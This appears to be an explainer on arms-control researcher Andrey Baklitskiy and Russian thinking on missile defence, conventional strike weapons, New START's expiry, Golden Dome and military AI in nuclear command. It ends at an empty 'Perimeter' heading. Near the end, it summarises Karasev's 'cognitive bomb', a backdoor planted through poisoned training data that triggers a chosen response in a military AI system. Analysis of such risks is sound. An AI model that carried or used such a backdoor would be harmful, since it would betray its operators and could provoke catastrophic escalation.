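# Andrey Baklitskiy on Russian Views of Military AI and Strategic Stability

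## Who Baklitskiy is and what strategic stability means

Andrey Baklitskiy is a Russian specialist in nuclear arms control and a senior researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva. He writes mostly about the nuclear relationship between Russia and the United States: what each side's weapons could do to the other's, which of those weapons a treaty might limit, and how the two countries could stumble into using nuclear weapons. Much of this work explains Russian official and expert thinking to people outside Russia. Diplomats and researchers now want to know where artificial intelligence (AI) fits into that thinking. Baklitskiy's work answers only part of that question because he has written hardly anything about AI, though he has covered missiles and interceptors in detail.

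### Career and audiences

Baklitskiy earned a degree in regional studies at the Ural Federal University and qualified as a simultaneous interpreter. In 2011 he joined PIR Center, a Moscow think tank that works on nuclear nonproliferation, as an intern. He later ran its internet project and then its information programme, and from 2014 to 2017 he headed its programme on Russia and nuclear nonproliferation. PIR Center publishes in Russian and English, so his readers included both Russian and foreign specialists from the start.

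Baklitskiy later held posts at two Russian Foreign Ministry schools, as a research fellow at the Diplomatic Academy and a senior research fellow at MGIMO University, where, according to European Leadership Network's *Andrey Baklitskiy*, he also taught. His audience there was Russian diplomats and students who hoped to become diplomats. As a visiting fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), he reached a Washington policy audience. He also joined several "track 2" groups on US–Russian strategic relations, which are unofficial talks where experts test ideas that governments are not ready to discuss. He belongs to the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, German and Russian experts who draft arms control proposals.

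Baklitskiy now works in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme at UNIDIR, where his research focuses on nuclear risk reduction and nuclear arms control (UNIDIR, *Andrey Baklitskiy*). He still held this post in May 2026, when Zubenko interviewed him for PIR Center (*Fatigue Without a Breakthrough*, 2026). At UNIDIR he writes for the diplomats of every UN member state, most of which have no nuclear weapons. He has also kept a tie to Moscow through the think tank PIR Center, where he has sat on the Advisory Board since 2024 (PIR Center, *Baklitskiy, Andrey A*).

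### Strategic stability

In December 2019 PIR Center published a Russian-language paper by Baklitskiy on new arms technologies and strategic stability. According to PIR Center's announcement (2019), he defines strategic stability in the classical sense as a state of relations between Russia and the United States in which neither side has an incentive to launch a nuclear first strike. An English paper, *High-precision long-range conventional systems and their impact on strategic stability* (Baklitskiy, 2020), followed in February 2020. It discusses the weapons one by one and is very probably a version of the Russian text, since its opening paragraph is nearly the same and it covers the same weapons.

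Under this definition, two hostile governments can still have a stable nuclear relationship as long as neither would gain by striking first. The Soviet Union and the United States developed the idea during the Cold War, and Baklitskiy takes his account of how to sustain stability from their 1990 joint statement. In it, they promised to seek agreements that would make nuclear forces more likely to survive an attack, remove the incentive to strike first, and maintain a suitable relationship between strategic offence and defence.

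If enough of a country's nuclear weapons survive an attack, it can use them to retaliate, an ability called second-strike capability. Britain, for example, keeps its whole arsenal on submarines, which an attacker would struggle to find. Each new Prime Minister writes "letters of last resort" to be opened if an enemy nuclear strike has destroyed the government. Baklitskiy and Opatowski (2024) mention the letters in *Nuclear Risks* when describing a retreat that UNIDIR held in 2023 for experts from the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT).

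The opposite threat is counterforce, which means attacking an opponent's nuclear forces and their command system, for instance missile silos and the bunkers from which launch orders are sent. A country that expects to lose its forces this way has a reason to use them early, and an opponent confident of success has a reason to attack.

Defences belong in the definition because they can make a first strike more tempting. Suppose that a country has 1,000 warheads and its rival can intercept 40. Against a full salvo, the interceptors are close to useless. But if the rival strikes first and destroys 950 warheads, the interceptors can stop 40 of the 50 that remain, and a reckless leader might find the other ten bearable. The numbers are invented, but this is the reasoning behind a passage that Baklitskiy quotes from a volume edited by Andrey Kokoshin, a former secretary of Russia's Security Council.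 According to the passage, nobody should judge American missile defence apart from American offensive forces, including the conventional ones.

### The weapons that could upset it

Baklitskiy begins with whether the United States could disarm Russia using only long-range, high-precision conventional missiles such as the Tomahawk. Some Russian analysts think it could, but he reports that most think it impossible because the warheads are too weak, the targets are hard to find, there are too few missiles, and an attack on that scale could not come as a surprise. He agrees with the majority about the existing arsenal, but he worries about an attack that combines conventional and nuclear missiles. He also thinks that a purely conventional attack would probably hit installations that serve both conventional and nuclear weapons, and that this could turn the war nuclear.

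In 2019 the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which had banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. American missiles of that class in Europe or Asia, close to Russia's borders, would add to the threat. How much they added would depend on their type, number and location, but Baklitskiy expected them to weaken stability in any case. He also expected Russia to respond with measures that would raise tension further. He favoured a moratorium on deploying such missiles.

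He is more ambivalent about hypersonic boost-glide vehicles, which are launched by rocket and then glide and manoeuvre towards the target at more than five times the speed of sound. Russia's version, Avangard, carries a nuclear warhead and is meant to get past missile defences. He argues that one could see it as good for stability to the extent that it cancels out those defences. The American designs were to have shorter ranges, higher precision and conventional warheads. Commanders could therefore use them in a conventional war, and Russia would not know what an approaching glider carried or where it would land. The argument follows from the definition of strategic stability if one accepts that Avangard is only for retaliation, but it is also convenient for Moscow, since it makes the Russian weapon stabilising and the American one not. Baklitskiy adds that the Russian programme has a drawback,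 because American advocates of hypersonic weapons point to it when they ask for money.

Baklitskiy was sceptical about the last candidate, missile defence in space, because of its cost. In 2011 the director of the US Missile Defense Agency estimated that a global system would take 960 satellites, $282 billion and ten years of work. If the United States went ahead, Baklitskiy expected it to begin with a smaller constellation that would do little more than existing defences and whose satellites Russia could attack.

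At the end of 2019, Baklitskiy predicted that none of these weapons would have much effect on strategic stability in the short or medium term, provided that Russia could retaliate and the other side believed it could. In 2017 President Trump said that American missile defence was 97 per cent effective, a figure that Baklitskiy considered badly wrong. A commander-in-chief who believes such a figure might take a risk that the real balance of forces would not justify.

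### Warning, command and the human in the loop

Weapons that survive an attack are of little use to leaders who do not know the attack has begun or cannot get an order through. Early warning means detecting missiles while they are still on their way, usually with satellites and radars, and with people to interpret the signals. The best-known example, described in the World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war* (2018), is that of Soviet Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov. One night in 1983, he was in a bunker outside Moscow, monitoring computers that sifted satellite data for signs of an American launch, when they reported incoming missiles. Petrov correctly judged that the alarm was false.

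In UNIDIR's *Dynamite makes a poor building material* (2025), a commentary on Kathryn Bigelow's film *A House of Dynamite*, Baklitskiy points out that many nuclear-armed states lack robust early warning and might first learn of an incoming missile when it hit them. States that do have early warning face the temptation to launch on warning, before the attack lands. Baklitskiy and Opatowski note that fear of a disarming strike could push a country towards this posture. Launching on warning protects the weapons but leaves only minutes to catch a mistake like the one Petrov caught.

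Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers the people and systems that detect attacks, support decisions and transmit launch orders. In a simple case, a radar crew reports a launch, advisers brief the president, the president decides, and a coded message goes to a submarine. Usage varies a little. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024) lists early warning as an element of nuclear deterrence separate from NC3.

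Debates about AI in these systems lean on three phrases about where the person stands.

- A human is *in the loop* when the machine cannot complete an action until a person approves it. A launch that needs a president's order is the obvious example. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, cites the agreement of November 2024 between Presidents Biden and Xi that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch.
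- A human is *on the loop* when the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as with an air-defence battery that fires automatically under an operator's eye.
- A human is *out of the loop* when nobody can step in. An interceptor that chooses among several objects in its last seconds of flight, with no link back to its crew, works this way.

Each phrase describes one decision, but a nuclear launch involves many. A president may be in the loop for the launch order and know nothing about the software that sorted the radar data an hour earlier. Human approval also does not guarantee much independent thought. SIPRI (2025) warns that opaque recommendations from an AI decision-support system can bias a decision-maker towards acting.

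### How much of his work concerns AI

Baklitskiy's early work at PIR Center was on nonproliferation. In 2013 and 2014, he took part in preparatory meetings for the NPT's review conference. He also edited a white paper on a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. PIR Center still lists the Iranian nuclear programme among his subjects.

The 2019 and 2020 papers deal with strategic weapons, as does another PIR Center paper from February 2021. In it he asked what arms control could do about missile defences, lasers and strategic conventional weapons (long-range, high-precision non-nuclear weapons that can hit strategically important targets). He thought banning them outright was unrealistic. According to PIR Center's summary (2021), he considered limits on numbers and performance more feasible, and wanted to ban only missile defences in space or outside a country's own territory.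 Another 2021 article explains the "strategic equation", Russia's name for negotiating over all the weapons that affect strategic stability.

Baklitskiy explained for Wilton Park, a British centre for policy discussions, why nuclear escalation is a risk in the war in Ukraine and why he considers "tactical nuclear weapons" a misnomer. The report on the UNIDIR retreat came out in 2024 and the film commentary in November 2025. In the May 2026 interview, Zubenko asked him about the NPT Review Conference then under way in New York. He talked about fatigue among the delegations, the stalled disarmament agenda and the attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities, but neither he nor Zubenko brought up AI.

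None of these works is mainly about AI. The 2020 English paper never mentions it. The paper comes closest in a sentence on "Brilliant Pebbles", an old American plan for autonomous interceptors in orbit, where Baklitskiy passes on a suggestion from Kokoshin's volume that Washington might revive the plan. The retreat report mentions AI in two passages. One lists it with cyber capabilities as a technology that complicates the line between nuclear and non-nuclear forces, and the other proposes further work on the responsible use of AI.

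At the think tank PIR Center, Vadim Kozyulin, rather than Baklitskiy, wrote about military AI. In 2019, the year of Baklitskiy's paper on new weapons, it published Kozyulin's study of AI in the military sphere, *Искусственный интеллект в военной сфере* (Kozyulin, 2019). Kozyulin wrote that no officer or politician anywhere would admit to letting AI make strategic decisions, for example in early warning. When PIR Center held a seminar on military AI in April 2026, Kozyulin was again the expert it quoted, saying that people are responsible for killing with such systems (PIR Center, 2026).

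Baklitskiy carefully explains what Russian strategists fear and why. Others can try to place AI within this framework, but their conclusions are inferences from his work rather than his own claims.

### Why he does not speak for Moscow

Baklitskiy is not a spokesman, though he is easy to mistake for one because he is a Russian with two Foreign Ministry schools on his CV who writes about Russian fears from a UN office. UNIDIR is an autonomous institute within the United Nations, funded by voluntary contributions. The Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland supported the project behind the retreat report. According to a note in the report, its authors alone are responsible for its views, which are not necessarily those of the UN or UNIDIR.

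The retreat report gives only indirect evidence of Moscow's views. In it, Baklitskiy and Opatowski summarize a discussion among 14 non-governmental experts, some of them former officials. The participants met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The Russians among them described what they believed Moscow saw as the three main risks: a disarming counterforce strike, a limited nuclear exchange that runs out of control, and the spread of nuclear materials and technology. AI was not one of the three. Baklitskiy and Opatowski caution that none of these views are necessarily official policy.

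When Baklitskiy writes in his own name, his views sometimes differ from those of any government. He ends the film commentary by complaining that there is dynamite in our walls and that we plan to add more instead of removing it. No nuclear-armed state, including Russia, describes its deterrent that way. On other points he agrees with Moscow. In 2020, while working at the Diplomatic Academy, he recommended a moratorium on intermediate-range missiles close to one that President Putin had announced in February 2019. A sceptical reader may suspect official influence, although President Macron of France had by then also raised the Russian proposal as a possible starting point for talks.

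## How US missile defence and conventional weapons enter Russian calculations

In February 2021 Russia and the United States extended New START, the 2010 treaty limiting their long-range nuclear forces, for five years. Moscow wanted the talks on a successor to follow its "strategic equation", also called the "security equation". Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov said that the equation should take in all arms, nuclear and non-nuclear, offensive and defensive, that are "capable of resolving strategic tasks". Baklitskiy (2020), in *Solving the Strategic Equation*, tried to work out what this would mean for missile defence and strategic conventional weapons. (The journal issue carries the date 2020, but he finished the article in early 2021.)

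Baklitskiy describes a general understanding of the whole relationship, rather than the formula the name suggests. The two governments would then turn that understanding into several separate agreements. He chose two areas where the old limits had disappeared after the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002 and later from the INF Treaty.

### Interceptors in silos and interceptors at sea

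An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) climbs under power for a few minutes, then releases its warheads, which coast through space and fall back into the atmosphere. While its engines burn, the missile is easy to see and still carries all its warheads, but an interceptor has to be close by and very fast to reach it. Once the warheads are in space, their path is predictable, but they are hard to tell from the light decoys that fly with them. Existing strategic defences mostly try to hit the warheads in space.

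The best-known American interceptors sit in silos, 40 in Alaska and 4 in California. When Baklitskiy wrote, they had hit their targets in 11 of 19 tests since 1999. The Pentagon cancelled an improved version in 2019, and he did not expect a replacement before the late 2020s. He concluded that these 44 interceptors would not threaten Russia's strategic forces for at least a decade. They are popular with American voters and with both parties in Congress, so he thought any attempt to negotiate them away would fail.

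He worried more about the SM-3, a smaller interceptor carried on US Navy ships. Its Block IIA version reaches about 4.5 kilometres per second, up from 3 for the previous version. In November 2020 a Block IIA hit a target that imitated an ICBM, and the Pentagon planned to buy more than 300. The Navy would soon have 48 ships able to fire SM-3s. Each ship has 90 or more launch tubes, which can also hold cruise missiles and other weapons, so outsiders cannot know how many interceptors are on board.

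The higher speed would help an interceptor near Europe catch a Russian missile while its engines still burn. Speed matters less against a warhead already coasting through space, because the interceptor only has to cross a path that is easy to calculate. Baklitskiy argues that defence against these warheads depends on the total number of interceptors.

Later in 2021 he returned to the subject with two co-authors in *Missile Defense and the Offense-Defense Relationship*, a paper for the Deep Cuts Commission (Baklitskiy, Cameron and Pifer, 2021). They point out that one successful test does not prove that a weapon is reliable, and that in a war many of the ships would be escorting aircraft carriers, far from the American coast they would need to defend. They doubt that this would reassure Moscow, where planners could imagine dozens of ships with perhaps 50 interceptors each. The total would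 be more than a thousand interceptors, several times the planned purchase.

### Precise missiles and nuclear command

Governments have no common definition of a strategic conventional weapon. The Russian Defence Ministry's handbook sets the threshold for long range at 400 kilometres, while New START's protocol sets it at 600 kilometres for air-launched cruise missiles.

Baklitskiy's warning about strikes on installations that serve both conventional and nuclear forces also covers nuclear command and control, which he considers a target well suited to such weapons. He does not spell out the steps to escalation, but it could begin if American missiles, meant only to slow the Russian army, hit a communications centre that also passes orders to nuclear missile regiments. Officers in Moscow would lose contact with the nuclear forces, would be unable to tell whether a disarming strike had begun,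 and would have to consider launching while they still could.

Russian missiles create the same ambiguity for NATO. Baklitskiy lists nuclear versions of nearly all of Russia's long-range conventional missiles, including the Kalibr cruise missile, whereas the American Tomahawk has been purely conventional since 2013. A NATO radar crew tracking a Kalibr would have at least as much reason to fear a nuclear warhead as a Russian crew tracking a Tomahawk.

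According to Baklitskiy and colleagues, Russian military writers discuss a mostly conventional American attack, which would combine cruise missiles and gliders with other weapons such as AI-controlled drone swarms. They say little about an American nuclear missile attack. Russian planners appear to fear that a mostly conventional attack could disable much of their nuclear forces and leave the rest to face American missile defences.

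### A worked example

Baklitskiy does not put this fear into numbers, so the calculation here is an illustration and not his own. Let Russia have *N* warheads, of which a share *s* survives an American first strike. The United States has *I* interceptors, and each destroys one warhead with probability *p*. On average, then:

arriving warheads = *sN* − *pI*, or zero if the result is negative.

The calculation uses *N* = 1,550, the New START ceiling on deployed warheads, and *p* = 0.55, roughly the success rate that the interceptors in Alaska and California have achieved in tests. It then adds 300 SM-3s with the same *p*.

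| Surviving share *s* | Surviving warheads | Arriving, 44 interceptors | Arriving, 344 interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 775 | 751 | 586 |
| 0.1 | 155 | 131 | 0 |

The 300 extra interceptors can stop 165 warheads at most. Cutting the share of warheads that survive a first strike from a half to a tenth removes 620 before the United States fires any interceptors. Russia therefore has more to fear from the first strike than from the defences, which become decisive only when very few warheads are left. This is the best argument for assessing conventional missiles and defences together, since an American negotiator who discusses only one of them can honestly call it harmless.

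The zero in the table depends on assumptions that favour the defence, namely that every interceptor is within reach of a target, the radars survive, the SM-3 does as well against real warheads as the silo-based interceptors do in scripted tests, and Russia uses no decoys. The formula also assigns each interceptor a different warhead, which is impossible with 344 interceptors and 155 warheads. If the United States fired all the interceptors at once and spread them evenly, about 28 warheads would get through. If each warhead came with three perfect decoys and the United States fired at most one interceptor at each object, about 108 warheads would get through.

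Other assumptions favour Russia. The calculation assumes that every surviving missile launches and works, and its figure of 1,550 includes weapons assigned to bombers. Baklitskiy and colleagues put the number of warheads on Russia's deployed missiles at more than 1,400.

A surviving share of one tenth is itself a strong assumption, because the attacker would have to destroy silos, mobile launchers and submarines at nearly the same time. Baklitskiy has reported that most Russian analysts think conventional missiles could not do this. Anything that made the launchers easier to find, such as AI-assisted tracking, would lower *s*.

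The attacker also has a cost advantage. Baklitskiy and colleagues assume that each silo-based interceptor costs $65 million and calculate that three of them have a 91 per cent chance of destroying one warhead. If three decoys accompany the warhead and the first four interceptors all miss, the United States has to fire another twelve, bringing the total cost to $1.04 billion. An extra warhead or decoy costs the attacker far less than that.

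### What he would limit, and why he doubts it would work

Baklitskiy would exclude the interceptor silos in Alaska and California from negotiations, which would cover mobile interceptors and those based abroad. The United States would keep enough interceptors to stop a few missiles from a country such as North Korea but too few to threaten Russia's deterrent, and the two sides would review the number every five or ten years.

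Inspectors could not count SM-3s without seeing what else was in a ship's launch tubes, so Baklitskiy suggested counting missile defence ships instead. The US Navy would assign missile defence to a limited number of ships and give them features that Russian satellites could recognise. He thought the Navy might be interested, because its chief had said in 2018 that he wanted the Navy to get out of long-term missile defence work.

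He and his co-authors also floated a simpler cap of 125 strategic interceptors on each side, covering the American silo-based interceptors and the system around Moscow. Each country could roughly double its interceptors under this cap. In their worked example, even after a devastating first strike, 125 interceptors would stop only about 69 of 155 retaliatory warheads, and 86 would get through.

Baklitskiy would also restrict exports of strategic defences, which would affect both Russia and the United States. Russia has sold its S-400 air defence system to China and Turkey, and the S-400's successor, the S-500, is meant to stop some ICBM warheads. He wants no interceptors in space or on aircraft, and in his February 2021 paper for PIR Center he extends this to lasers. Powerful lasers in space or on aircraft would pose the greatest danger to Russian missiles, since the atmosphere hampers those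 on land and at sea. He regards short-range lasers for air defence as inevitable.

Baklitskiy thinks that the United States and Russia could make declarations about conventional cruise missiles similar to those Washington and Moscow made about nuclear ones in 1991. Each declared then that it would deploy no more than 880 long-range nuclear cruise missiles at sea. The United States planned to have 637 and the Soviet Union had about 100. The ceiling was well above what either side intended to deploy, so it did nothing to reduce the imbalance between them, which weakens the precedent.

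He doubted that any of this would be easy. Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, he expected simple and conspicuous limits to last longest, and nothing on his list is simple. The United States has far more long-range conventional missiles than Russia and must also consider China's, so it has little reason to bargain. He thought new Russian weapons, such as the Zircon hypersonic missile, might change that. He wrote that even keeping the existing limits on nuclear arms for another five years was "not a given".

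### How serious the threat is

The Russian experts cited in the article do not think current American defences endanger Russia. Baklitskiy reports that Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general, argued that neither country's existing system threatens the other's strategic forces. Alexei Arbatov, a veteran arms control scholar, found that today's defences do not change the strategic balance. Viktor Yesin, another retired general, agreed about the present but noted that the American system is global and has no declared end point.

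Baklitskiy's view is closest to Yesin's. He and his co-authors also consider the current defences ineffective against a major power but still destabilising, because Russian planners must prepare for whatever the United States might build in ten or twenty years. As evidence, they cite Russia's investment after 2002 in the Avangard glider, the nuclear-powered Poseidon underwater drone and the nuclear-powered Burevestnik cruise missile, all of which can get around a missile shield.

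Podvig (2024), a specialist on Russian nuclear forces who has also written for UNIDIR, goes further. He argues that missile defence clearly cannot meaningfully undermine Russia's deterrent, although Moscow has often presented it as a threat to that deterrent. He also questions whether the new Russian weapons are effective. He thinks they served a political purpose by letting Moscow conclude that it had an adequate answer to missile defence. In his view, missile defence was no longer Moscow's central issue, and an offer to discuss it would probably not have brought Russia back to talks.

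According to Podvig, Moscow has valued arms control mainly as proof that Washington treats it as an equal and acknowledges its concerns. He notes that Russia accepted unequal terms in earlier treaties, including New START, which left the United States able to double its deployed warheads. If he is right, a clever scheme for counting ships would achieve little while the wider relationship stayed hostile. He thinks a future treaty could simply repeat New START's preamble, which recognised the link between offence and defence and stated that current defences did not undermine either side's forces.

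The worked example supports Podvig on the military question, because the defences matter only after an almost perfect first strike. It does not show what Russian planners believe. Baklitskiy and colleagues say they tend to overestimate any defensive system, and a government can waste a lot of money responding to an exaggerated threat.

### Golden Dome

Eight months after Podvig wrote, President Trump ordered a shield against missile attacks from all adversaries, including Russia and China. The programme, Golden Dome, is much more ambitious than anything in Baklitskiy's 2021 papers. Its most contentious part is a fleet of space-based interceptors. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) describes these as satellites that would ram missiles during their powered ascent. Scoles reports in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in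 orbit* (2026) that the United States might need thousands of them.

Such interceptors would change the worked example because destroying a missile early destroys every warhead it carries. If each missile carried four warheads, 100 interceptors within reach and with the same *p* would destroy 220 warheads instead of 55. The fleet would have to be so large because only a fraction of the satellites would be over Russia at any moment.

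According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, outlined a more modest first stage in September 2026. By 2028 the Pentagon would connect existing systems to protect against attacks by "rogue" states and surprise strikes on the national leadership. Newer technologies would follow by 2035. The same source reports that twelve contractors have passed ground tests for space-based interceptors and that flight tests will begin in 2027. Guetlein puts the programme's cost at $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates that a system that does everything in Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years.

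The Senate majority leader signalled in September that Congress was unlikely to provide a further $18 billion for Golden Dome, and Guetlein had already warned that the effort would probably end without additional money, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth*.

The first stage is close to the limited defence that Baklitskiy was prepared to accept, although how close depends on how many interceptors the Pentagon deploys and where. He wanted to ban the interceptors in orbit. In October 2021 he and his co-authors thought a ban was possible because no country seemed to have a serious programme. The United States now has one, so a ban would mean giving up existing work and contracts.

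Moscow's reaction to Golden Dome has varied. On 8 May 2025 Russia and China accused Washington of seeking a first-strike capability (Liang, *China, Russia Sharpen 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Critique*, 2025). Less than two weeks later, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov called the shield "a sovereign matter for the United States". He was speaking two days after a friendly phone call between Trump and Putin (The Moscow Times, 2025). By 6 June Ryabkov had told the state news agency that Golden Dome and similar programmes created serious new obstacles to arms control (TASS, *US Golden Dome project could obstruct arms control, senior Russian diplomat warns*). The shift in tone within a month fits Podvig's view that politics drives the issue, though the difference between Peskov's and Ryabkov's statements may just reflect their roles as spokesman and arms control negotiator.

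### The end of New START

Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, but promised to stay within the treaty's limits. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe them for one more year after the treaty expired. The White House press secretary said the idea sounded "pretty good", but the US gave no formal answer (Arms Control Association, *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia's Foreign Ministry complained that Washington was deliberately ignoring its ideas and said that Russia would act responsibly but was ready to take "military-technical countermeasures" (The Kyiv Independent, *Russia claims US ignored offers to extend nuclear arms control agreement*).

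*N* no longer has a legal ceiling, so Russia is free to respond to new interceptors by adding warheads. The number it would need depends on how much of its force it expects to survive a first strike. To make up for the 165 warheads that 300 extra interceptors could stop, it would have to add 330 if half its force survived and 1,650 if only a tenth did. Pessimistic planning in Moscow could therefore make Russia's response to the same American purchase five times larger.

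Each side also knows less about the other, because no treaty now requires inspections and data exchanges. Boris Bondarev, a former Russian diplomat, expects a gradual return to an arms race and fears a "balance of uncertainty" (Bondarev, *Nuclear Arms Control Was Eroding Long Before New START's Expiration*, 2026). The treaty's expiration also weakens one of Baklitskiy's more reassuring judgements. He expected long-range hypersonic gliders to remain a niche weapon partly because New START capped the missiles that carry them. Now only their high price and narrow range of uses limit them.

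Baklitskiy does not appear to have published anything on Golden Dome or New START's expiry. He was fairly hopeful when the treaty was about to be extended. Baklitskiy (2021) wrote for the Carnegie Endowment that it had become fashionable among Russian experts to call traditional arms control obsolete, but he thought Moscow's efforts and the first progress might end the fashion. *New START's Expiration and the Need for Continued Nuclear Restraint*, a joint statement by the Deep Cuts Commission, calls for restraint and renewed dialogue, but it is weak evidence of what any one member, including Baklitskiy, thinks.

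In November 2026 Putin, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, 2026). They also reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, but this statement does not limit warheads or interceptors.

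## Where AI fits into Russian threat perceptions

Baklitskiy does not appear to have published his own argument about AI as a threat or a military tool. He came closest in the October 2021 paper for the Deep Cuts Commission, where he and his co-authors reported Russian military writers' fear of AI-controlled drone swarms but did not present it as their own. Other Russians have written about AI at length, but their views should not be attributed to him.

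Oleg Shakirov, a Russian researcher who once worked at PIR Center, surveyed this literature in the European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023). He found two groups of authors that only occasionally overlap. Those in military journals write about technical matters such as logistics, early warning and command, while those in international relations journals write about strategic stability and arms control. Shakirov adds that Russians lack a common vocabulary for AI among themselves. Foreign readers are more likely to read the second group because some of its work appears in English, but they may learn little from it about what the missile forces are building.

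### What an opponent's AI could do to Russian forces

Russia's submarines and mobile launchers survive mainly by being hard to find. Karasev (2020), in *Cyber Factors of Strategic Stability*, discusses the theory that autonomous sea drones could detect nuclear submarines, which would give an opponent a reason to strike first. In the earlier illustration, such detection would lower *s*, the share of warheads that survive a first strike. A fall from 0.5 to 0.4 would leave Russia with 155 fewer surviving warheads, almost as many as 300 extra interceptors could stop.

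Kozyulin's slides for PIR Center's April 2026 seminar describe Sea Hunter, an uncrewed American anti-submarine ship that might do this job. According to Kozyulin, it can stay at sea for 90 days and costs a fortieth as much to run as a crewed ship. At that price, a navy could afford to trail submarines continuously. But low cost and long endurance don't mean that the ship's sensors can keep track of a quiet submarine, or that it would survive long in waters the Russian navy defends.

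On land, Shakirov found Russian authors worried that AI-enabled drones could attack nuclear forces or their command infrastructure. Image recognition would help a drone find a launcher after jamming had cut its link to the operator. Kozyulin's slides describe Maven, a Pentagon programme that picks out targets in drone video, but Maven's early work used footage from small drones over Iraq, where air defences were no obstacle. Searching Russian forests for mobile missiles would be much harder. In June 2025, Ukraine showed that drones can reach part of the nuclear force by smuggling them into Russia in lorries and hitting long-range bombers at several air bases, but those bombers were parked in the open in known positions.

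An attacker could also target the command system instead of the launchers. Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at the Moscow institute IMEMO, considers strikes on nuclear command systems, on the ground and in space, the greatest threat in the overlap between space and cyber conflict. He points out in *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization* (2025) that these systems are well protected but were originally designed before there was any infrastructure in space. A warhead can't be used to retaliate if its crew never receives the order, so a successful cyberattack could lower *s* without destroying any missiles.

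Stefanovich does not call any of these technologies stabilising or destabilising in itself, because the effect depends on how a country uses it and how its opponent responds. He also lists the new technological threats in Russia's nuclear deterrence policy of November 2024: aerial drones, hypersonic weapons, directed-energy weapons and anti-satellite weapons in space. AI is not on his list, though it could improve all of these weapons. Baklitskiy's work similarly shows concern about weapons that can reach Russia's nuclear forces, regardless of the software that guides them.

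Kozyulin argues more broadly that military AI can undermine arms race stability, in which neither side has an incentive to build up its forces sharply. He distinguishes this from crisis stability, in which neither side has a serious incentive or ability to strike first even in a crisis. As evidence, he says that the US defence budget grew by 26 per cent between 2010 and 2024, and its research and development portion by 129 per cent, to $145 billion. That money also pays for aircraft, satellites and much else, so it is a poor measure of an AI arms race. The comparison with Russia is even weaker, because one slide uses a report to the UN for 2016 to put Russian military research at 687 million roubles (about €10 million), which is far too low for a country with Russia's missile programmes.

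### AI in Russia's own nuclear forces

The Russian missile forces have been interested in AI for years. In an earlier article for the Russian International Affairs Council, Stefanovich notes that the missile forces' official encyclopaedia has an entry on military AI. It covers decision support, missile guidance and "expert systems", programs that apply stored specialist knowledge to a problem. His examples from the Russian technical literature are modest. A 2015 paper proposed automating the supply of units with mobile intercontinental missiles. In 2018 another team described a neural network, tested on air conditioners, that predicts how much longer missile components will last.

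A mistake in such a system could leave a launcher without fuel or a spare part, but it would not start a war. Automated guarding of missile bases would be riskier, because a machine that misidentified a technician as a saboteur could kill someone or set off an alarm during a crisis. Shakirov recommends that governments study how AI in auxiliary systems could affect the functions that nuclear command depends on.

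Early warning matters more, since Russia keeps the option of launching before an attack lands. Stefanovich expects AI to help estimate an attack's size, origin and possible intent, and then to help prepare a response. Karasev thinks better analysis of sensor data could strengthen stability by making a mistaken launch less likely. He also expects expert systems to process more information in the few minutes available.

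Stefanovich worries that officers could come to rely entirely on the machine's conclusions. They would still assess the situation and make the decisions, but "solely on 'machine' data". He finds this much more threatening than machines acting without people.

Both men could be right. The risk of a mistaken launch depends on how often the system raises a false alarm and how often people believe it. To take invented figures, if AI made false alarms ten times rarer, but officers who used to accept one false alarm in a hundred now accepted one in five, they would accept twice as many false alarms as before. Testing the software alone would therefore not show whether AI reduces the risk.

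One defence is to have people check the data themselves. Extracts from Shakirov's bibliography include a Russian account in which radars and command posts detected a missile launch, but staff confirmed it only after analysing the missile's parameters. This check is much less useful if staff see only a summary from the same software that raised the alarm.

An opponent could also turn Russia's AI against it. Karasev describes a "cognitive bomb", a hidden flaw that an attacker plants through bad training data to produce a chosen response when a particular pattern appears. An attacker could also feed misleading data to a system already in service, or alter what the operator sees. Keeping the system off public networks helps, but he notes that insiders and infected components can get around this. Karasev was writing about narrow programs that recognise images or speech. AI agents that plan and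 carry out tasks in many steps would give an attacker more to manipulate. By 2026 Kozyulin's slides covered such agents and the Pentagon's plans to try them in battle management.

Kozyulin's main concern in this area is that armed forces may run short of time when they hand intelligence and command work to AI. He calls this *Zeitnot*, the chess term for having almost no time left on the clock. He compares it with automated trading, where an order takes about three milliseconds to go through, and with the railways, telegraph and mobilisation plans that helped lead Europe into the First World War. According to PIR Center, he said at the seminar that people already carry out commands issued by AI.

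This is compatible with Karasev's view that AI saves time, because the two describe different uses of the time saved. If software cuts the analysis of a warning from four minutes to one, a president gains three minutes to think. If planners then shorten the procedure, or the opponent fields faster weapons because it fears a quicker response, the gain disappears. Karasev himself quotes the researchers Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer, who wrote that when strategic stability is under threat "some remainder of human slowness is a good thing".

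### Perimeter

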